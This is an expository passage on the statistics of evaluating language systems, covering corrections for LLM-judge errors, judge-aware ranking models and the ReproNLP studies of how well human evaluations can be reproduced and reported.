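Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge no better than the system it evaluates can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. A case with right-or-wrong answers shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly and a judge gives the right verdict on 80% of its answers. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are rejections of right answers. Even then, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is only 0.375. As both accuracies approach 100%, this best-case value approaches one half.

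The limit concerns a single system's accuracy, so it doesn't directly apply to differences in translation scores. The limit matters most for the strongest systems, because an evaluator may have no better model to judge them.

### Modelling a judge's errors

When the labels are yes or no, such as whether an output contains a factual error, researchers can instead estimate how often the judge is wrong. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. A correction from medical testing, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gives the true share of faulty outputs:

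true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 24% of A's outputs as bad. If it catches 80% of A's bad outputs and has a false-alarm rate of 10% on the good ones, the true rate of bad outputs is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. If the judge also flags 24% of B's outputs, with the same catch rate but a false-alarm rate of 15%, B's true rate is only about 14%. Using A's error rates for both systems would produce a false tie, so a comparison needs human labels for each system's outputs. These rates are also hard to estimate. A false-alarm rate of 10% measured on 50 good outputs has a standard error of about 4 points, nearly as large as the 5-point difference between the false-alarm rates for A and B.

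In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate together with the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, by finding the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. With large samples, this is as precise as prediction-powered methods. To do better with small samples, they restrict the catch rate and false-alarm rate to plausible ranges, which they calculate from the human labels.

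In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered estimates and similar methods. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

This approach introduces some bias. Shen and colleagues use one range for the judge's catch rate and another for its false-alarm rate. Each range should contain the true value 75% of the time, so at least one of the two will miss it in roughly 44% of studies. Their mathematical analysis covers a version that fixes each rate at a single value. In that version, a wrong value causes a bias that remains however many labels the researcher collects. When faults are rare, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate causes far more bias than an equal mistake in the catch rate. If 5% of outputs are faulty,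 it causes 19 times as much.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use no human labels at all. They extend the Bradley-Terry model to several judge models:

P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

*s* is a system's strength, as before, and γₖ is how sharply judge *k* distinguishes between systems. If two strengths differ by 0.5, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the stronger system 73% of the time, and one with γ = 0.2 prefers it 52% of the time. A program estimates the strengths and the γ values together, so judges that choose almost at random have less influence. In simulations, the ordinary model, which treats all judges alike, gave narrower intervals around wrong estimates as the data grew, while the new model's 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

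Those simulations used data generated from the new model itself, which assumes that all judges share one underlying ranking. As Xu and colleagues point out, a high γ means that a judge agrees strongly with that ranking, not that the ranking is correct. If most judges prefer long answers, the estimated ranking will favor systems that write them, and a judge that checks the facts may look unreliable. The problem is worse with only two systems. Because γ must be positive, a judge that usually prefers B when the others prefer A can only get a value near zero, so the model treats its disagreement as noise.

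| Method | Human labels | Main assumption | Result if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered evaluation | A random sample of items | People rated a representative set of items | Bias from the choice of items |
| Rogan–Gladen | Enough to estimate the judge's error rates | The error rates are the same on unlabelled outputs | Bias, which is larger for a weak judge |
| Shen and colleagues' method | A small random sample | The judge's true error rates lie within the chosen ranges | Bias that more labels may not remove |
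| Xu and colleagues' method | None | The judges share one ranking, and it is the right one | The judges' shared bias becomes the result |

Prediction-powered evaluation is the safest of these methods for comparing two systems on a 0–100 scale, because the researcher can guarantee its main assumption by choosing the human-rated items at random. Methods that model a judge's errors suit yes-or-no labels and need a separate check that the judge makes the same kinds of error on both systems.

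## Repeating and reporting an evaluation

A human evaluation records how one group of raters judged the systems. Researchers can test whether other raters would rank the systems in the same order by running a reproduction, which repeats the evaluation as closely as possible, usually with the same outputs and new raters.

Some disagreement between a study and its repeat is normal. Suppose A's true lead in human ratings in the constructed example is 2.0 points. A study of 100 items has a standard error of 2.0 points, so A would score higher in about 84% of such studies. Two such studies with different items and raters would disagree about which system scored higher 27% of the time, even if nobody made a mistake.

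*Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 149 researchers in NLP and machine learning. Of the 108 who had run a human evaluation in the previous five years, only 36 had tried to repeat one, whether their own or someone else's. The most common obstacle, reported by 26 of the 36, was getting the full details of the original design.

### Finding studies to repeat

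ReproHum, a project involving NLP labs in many countries, planned to have pairs of labs repeat a balanced set of published studies to learn what makes a human evaluation repeatable. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard it was to find suitable studies. The researchers searched papers from 2018 to 2022 in a leading conference and a leading journal for the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants".

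| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 177 |
| Contained a human evaluation that the labs could afford to repeat | 116 |
| Authors replied to emails | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough detail to continue | 20 |
| Every important property of at least one experiment was clear | 15 |

The 61 papers removed at the start included surveys, studies that needed specialists such as doctors, and studies that would have cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information for a repeat, so the team wrote to every paper's authors. For 71 papers, no one replied, even after reminders. Many authors who did reply could not supply the outputs or the rating interface, most often because they had since left their position and had not kept the files. In the end, 13% of the 116 papers were usable.

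These figures measure record-keeping, not accuracy. A study whose files have disappeared may have ranked the systems correctly, but nobody can check.

### Flaws in the original studies

The team chose six experiments from the usable papers and found flaws in five of them. They list six kinds:

- Mistakes in the published figures made systems look better or worse than they were.
- The number of items in the paper did not match the data files.
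- Raters did not see the items in random order, although the researchers had meant them to.
- Raters did very different amounts of work, although the paper reported equal amounts.
- Only some raters faced attention checks. Those who failed could do no more work, but their earlier ratings stayed in the data.
- The researchers used a preferred rater's judgements instead of an average.

A wrong item count may be harmless, but unequal workloads are more serious because they can let differences in raters' strictness change the systems' ranking.

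*The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) gives examples of how such problems affect a repeat evaluation. In one, a lab repeated a study by Lux and Vu in which listeners compared old and new versions of two speech systems, Tacotron and FastSpeech. The lab's results had a correlation of 0.001 with the original results, but swapping the two systems' labels raised the correlation to 0.989. Somebody had probably mixed up the audio files, but Belz and Thomson could not establish what had happened or which scores belonged to which system.

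In Lin and colleagues' study of dialogue summaries, three people rated the first ten items, but the researchers kept only the scores of the "most experienced" rater. The labs that repeated the study found that choosing a different rater for those ten items could change the ranking of the systems.

Having the raw ratings doesn't always let researchers confirm published results. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) describes two labs that recalculated scores from the original ratings in Atanasova and colleagues' study of fact-checking explanations. The labs' scores differed from the published ones and from each other.

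### The ReproNLP repeats

The ReproHum team abandoned its original plan and decided to standardise each study, correct its flaws where necessary, and then have two labs repeat it. Most of the results appeared in ReproNLP, a yearly event at which labs report repeats of published evaluations. ReproNLP followed two similar events, ReproGen 2021 and 2022. A ReproHum lab usually repeated the ratings for a single quality criterion on one dataset. The organisers supplied the materials and answered questions, and labs repeating the same study did not discuss it with each other.

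In 2023 the organisers tried to copy every detail of the original studies. They later gave this up as infeasible, and reasoned that an evaluation's results should hold despite minor differences. When a detail was missing, they agreed on one solution for both labs. The 2025 event included eight new repeats and was probably the last.

None of the 2023 repeats ranked the systems in the original order on every criterion. The most striking failure was in repeating Puduppully and Lapata's study of programs that turn sports statistics into text. A simple template program came last on grammar, coherence and conciseness in the original study and in one repeat, but first on all three in the other repeat. Neither the lab nor the organisers could explain why.

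Because the labs rated the original outputs, a successful repeat shows that new raters agree about those outputs but provides little evidence that the same system would win on a new test set.

### Measuring how close a repeat came

ReproNLP used several measures, which can give very different impressions of the same repeat.

CV* is a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples. It shows how far repeated measurements of one system's score differ, relative to their average. For *n* scores with average x̄ and standard deviation *s*,

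CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s / (c × x̄)

where *c* corrects for the tendency of small samples to understate the spread. It is about 0.798 for two scores and 0.886 for three.

For example, August and colleagues had two people check scientific definitions written by three systems. Both raters found errors in 33% of the definitions by a system called GeDi, and in 51% in the repeat evaluation. The average of these two percentages is 42, and their standard deviation is 18/√2 = 12.73. Dividing 12.73 by 0.798 gives 15.95, which is 0.380 of the average. Multiplying 0.380 by 1.125 and by 100 gives a CV* of 42.73, calculated before rounding.

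With two scores, CV* is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their average, here 18/42 or about 43%. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) classifies values up to about 10 as good, about 10 to 30 as medium, and higher values as poor.

CV* depends on how researchers express the score. If August and colleagues had reported the share of definitions without an agreed error, GeDi's scores would have been 67% and 49%, and CV* would have been 30.9 instead of 42.7, even though the raters' answers were the same. For similar reasons, researchers need to shift scales that do not start at zero before calculating CV*, so a rating of 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 3.71.

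Correlation between the original and repeated scores is unaffected by a shift that is equal for every system. But one or two extreme systems can inflate Pearson's coefficient, as they can when researchers test metrics. Kasner and Dušek counted redundancies in the outputs of six systems. In the repeat study, the counts for four systems rose from 0 or 1 to between 9 and 13, while the counts for the other two rose from 79 to 156 and from 41 to 84. Because of those two systems, the correlation was 0.99, although the average CV* was 149.72, the worst in any of these studies.

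For choosing between systems, the most direct measure of how well a repeated evaluation agrees with the original is the share of system pairs that keep their order. Random scores would keep about half the pairs in order, so one repeat of a study of meeting summaries, which kept 12 of 21, hardly confirms the original result. With three systems, a random order would match the original on all three pairs one time in six.

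### Three repeats from 2025

| Original study | Systems | Mean CV* against the original | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and Lapata, meaning of paraphrases | 4 | 4.8 and 5.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Yao and colleagues, readability of questions and answers | 3 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Gu and colleagues, overall quality of summaries | 2 | 43.5 and 23.3 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |

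Hosking and Lapata asked people which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence, and turned the choices into best-worst scores from −100 to 100. The leading system scored 58 in the original study and 57 in both repeats. The lowest scored −39 in the original study, then −46 and −45 in the repeats. Each repeat had 120 raters. The systems' scores were also far apart, which makes their order easier to reproduce. In the original study, the closest pair differed by 6 points and the next closest by 27.

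Yao and colleagues had five people rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, the readability of questions and answers about children's stories. When the evaluation was repeated, the new raters were much stricter. The average score fell from 4.71 to 3.85 for Yao's system, from 4.08 to 3.14 for the baseline and from 4.95 to 4.38 for the human-written text, but the ranking stayed the same.

A different lab had repeated the same evaluation in 2024 with a CV* of only 4.8, which was better than that of the stricter 2025 repeat. The system led the baseline by 0.63 points in the original evaluation, 0.35 in the 2024 repeat and 0.71 in the 2025 repeat. For someone choosing between the two systems, the 2025 repeat therefore came closer to the original result.

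Gu and colleagues compared summaries by their system, MemSum, with those by an older system, NeuSum. Raters gave the better summary a 1 and the other a 2, or gave both a 1 if the summaries were identical, so a lower average is better.

| Study | MemSum | NeuSum | MemSum's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.38 | 1.57 | 0.19 |
| One repeat | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Other repeat | 1.49 | 1.46 | −0.03 |

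The repeat that kept the order had the worse CV*, probably because of ties. If every rank was a 1 or a 2, the averages imply ties in about 5% of cases in the original and the second repeat, but about 40% in the first repeat. Extra ties lower both averages without favouring either system.

The reversal is also small, since a lead of 0.03 would disappear if raters had made the opposite choice in one or two of every hundred cases. The repeats suggest that MemSum's advantage is smaller than the original study reported, or too small for four raters to detect, but they give little reason to think that NeuSum is better.

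### What went with closer results

In their 2025 report, Belz and colleagues combined the results from 2023 to 2025, covering 26 criteria from 18 papers, and looked for properties associated with a low CV*.

The clearest pattern was that results tended to be closer when there were more raters. For 11 of the criteria, the original study and every repeat had six raters or fewer. Eight of these had a CV* above 25, and the other three all came from the study of dialogue summaries. Of the remaining 15 criteria, 14 had a CV* below 23.

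The evidence on response options is weaker. Seven of the nine criteria with a CV* below 11 gave raters at most three options, but so did ten of the other 17.

The average CV* was 16.4 for relative rating and 23.1 for direct rating. That difference depends on a few extreme results, since the medians are in the opposite order, at 20.5 for relative rating and 18.2 for direct rating. The average for relative rating also assumes that swapping the labels in Lux and Vu's study was right. Without the swap, it would be 18.8.

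The two worst results both came from counting. Kasner and Dušek's raters counted redundancies, and Puduppully and Lapata's counted the facts in a sentence that contradicted the data. Puduppully and Lapata's raters also counted the facts that the data supported. CV* was 84.8 for contradicted facts and 11.9 for supported ones, so counting alone doesn't explain the high CV*. Contradicted facts were rare in the original study. For the human-written texts, their average rose from 0.07 per sentence to 1.53 in one repeat and 0.66 in the other, and dividing by such small averages produces a very high CV*. Raters may also have disagreed about what counts as a separate fact, particularly with numbers.

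These comparisons can't show which property makes an evaluation more repeatable, because the properties overlap. Crowdsourced studies tend to have many raters, and several also had raters choose between two outputs. August and colleagues' check of scientific definitions had a CV* of 58.7, but it involved both a difficult judgement and only two raters. Criteria from the same paper also share raters and outputs, so the 26 results are not independent. The table uses the 2025 repeat of Yao's evaluation, and using the 2024 repeat instead would move that study from the middle of the list to near the top.

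A low CV* is also different from a stable order. August and colleagues' separate evaluation of fluency had a CV* of 26.9, yet both repeats preserved the order within all three pairs. An evaluator who wants a reliable order should probably recruit more raters, which is statistically sensible anyway. The case for fewer response options or relative rating is much less certain.

### Judge models as a tie-breaker

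When a repeat contradicts the original study, or two repeats contradict each other, it is hard to know which result to believe. In 2025 the ReproNLP organisers tried using language models as judges to help decide. They used as many different models as the original study had raters per item, gave them nearly the same instructions as the raters, and combined the answers in the same way. If they could not extract an answer from a model's output, they substituted a random one.

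They did this for three studies. In the study of scientific definitions, the models' judgments clearly agreed with the original. The figures are the percentages of definitions in which both raters, or both models, found an error.

| System | Original | Repeat | Judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 57 | 25 |
| GeDi | 33 | 51 | 35 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 | 85 |

For Gu's summaries, the models' results favored MemSum, as did those of the original study and the first repeat. In the remaining study, by Reif and colleagues, people rated how well six systems preserved a sentence's meaning. One system came first in the original and last in the repeat. The models' order matched the original study's for 10 of the 15 pairs of systems and the repeat's for 9, so it did not settle which order was right.

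Belz and colleagues argue that if the models agree strongly with each other, with the original study and with one repeat, the results of the other repeat are less likely to be accurate. They stress that this doesn't make it a bad study, since its raters may have been an unusual sample.

The argument is reasonable but, as with agreement between metrics, it requires the original raters and the models to make independent errors. If both missed mistakes in confident prose, they would agree on a wrong ranking. When the criterion is a matter of taste, the two groups of people may really have different preferences, and comparing them with the models can only show which group the models resemble more.

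Gu's case shows that agreement with an original evaluation can be weak evidence. With two systems, a coin toss would match the original result half the time. The models' average ranks were 1.33 for MemSum and 1.35 for NeuSum, an even smaller gap than in the repeat that their results supposedly outweighed.

Researchers decide whether to trust a judge model by comparing it with human ratings. If they use judge models to choose which human ratings to keep, comparing the judges with those ratings will make the judges look better than they are.

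The result for the scientific definitions is the most persuasive, because the order was clear and the models had a definite task. Even there, it would be much better evidence if people who know the subjects checked the disputed definitions against reliable sources. Where there are no facts to check, repeating the evaluation again with more raters would be more informative than a vote by models. Judge models are still useful for deciding which conflicts to investigate first, because they are cheap.

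### Recording what another lab would need

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form for recording the details of a human evaluation, such as the number of raters, the possible answers, and whether raters judged an output alone or against its source. The ReproHum project asked its labs to complete one before collecting ratings and then run the study exactly as the form describes.

Belz and colleagues found in 2023 that researchers could believe they had covered every question in the HEDS form, yet describe the details so generally that a reader could misunderstand them. They suggest asking an outsider to fill in the form from the paper and seeing where that person gets stuck, although this takes extra time.

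Releasing the outputs and individual ratings lets others check the calculation without recruiting new raters. Reif and colleagues published their scores only as a bar chart, so the lab that repeated the study estimated them by counting pixels. The ReproNLP organisers could not measure agreement on individual labels for some studies because they did not have all the original annotations. The release should include every output that raters saw, each rating with an anonymous rater code, the order in which outputs appeared, the instructions and the analysis code.

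Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting ratings, which makes it harder to choose a favourable criterion or rater after seeing the results. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, propose defining each step of an evaluation in advance, so that a program can carry out some or all of the steps and researchers can preregister the process in detail. Automation should prevent slips such as forgetting to shuffle the items, but it won't prevent mistakes in the program itself. The script for one study in the 2023 event had a bug, and two labs that used corrected versions got different counts from the same original data.

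Evaluations that use language models need other records. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a short reporting standard for systems that chain several steps, such as searching for documents and then answering a question. Researchers who follow it report the prompts, the judge's configuration, a copy of the retrieved material and the intermediate steps. Of 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 that Pattnayak and Bhatia examined, 75% lacked controls on randomness, such as a fixed seed, and 61% lacked the intermediate steps. The card complements HEDS, since a study that uses both people and a judge model needs a record of each. The paper's worked example shows that researchers can fill in the card, but not that it makes results easier to repeat.

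### Whether reporting rules help

In the 2024 survey by Thomson and colleagues, 81% of researchers said that they always or frequently take steps to make their published work reproducible. Audits of papers show less favorable results.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. They checked each paper for 20 details and gave credit for any information, however vague. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16, but the median paper reported 7. Of the papers, 23% omitted the number of raters and 15% omitted the number of rated samples. No paper used a power calculation to choose its sample size.

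In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model's output matched the final human labels about as often as two people agreed with each other. Papers usually reported how annotators were recruited (90%) and how many items they judged (86%). Far fewer reported any annotator training (19%) or released the annotation guidelines (34%). Studies that evaluated systems reported less than studies that built datasets, even though a paper's main claim may depend on the evaluation.

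Kunilovskaya and colleagues also tested whether reporting improved after 2022, when NLP conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about human annotation. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Reporting had been improving since 2018 and continued to improve after 2022, but more slowly. This doesn't prove that the checklist failed, because a similar checklist at a machine learning conference in 2021 may already have changed habits, and nobody knows how reporting would have changed without the new one.

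The results were more encouraging for an earlier checklist, from 2020, on computational experiments. Magnusson and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses and found evidence that papers reported more about efficiency, settings and summary statistics after it was introduced. Papers whose authors ticked "yes" more often were also accepted more often. This may be because those papers were better, but the link also gives authors a reason to tick "yes", and reviewers rarely check the answers, as Mei and colleagues point out.

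More complete reporting doesn't by itself make an evaluation's result stable. A form can record that a study had two raters and an ambiguous question, but it doesn't fix either problem. None of these audits tested whether well-documented evaluations give the same result when someone repeats them.

Before publishing, a team can test its records by asking a colleague who took no part in the study to recalculate the main results from the files meant for release, then rate a few items using only the written instructions. This takes a few hours and would expose missing files, unclear questions and many calculation errors while the people who can fix them are still available.
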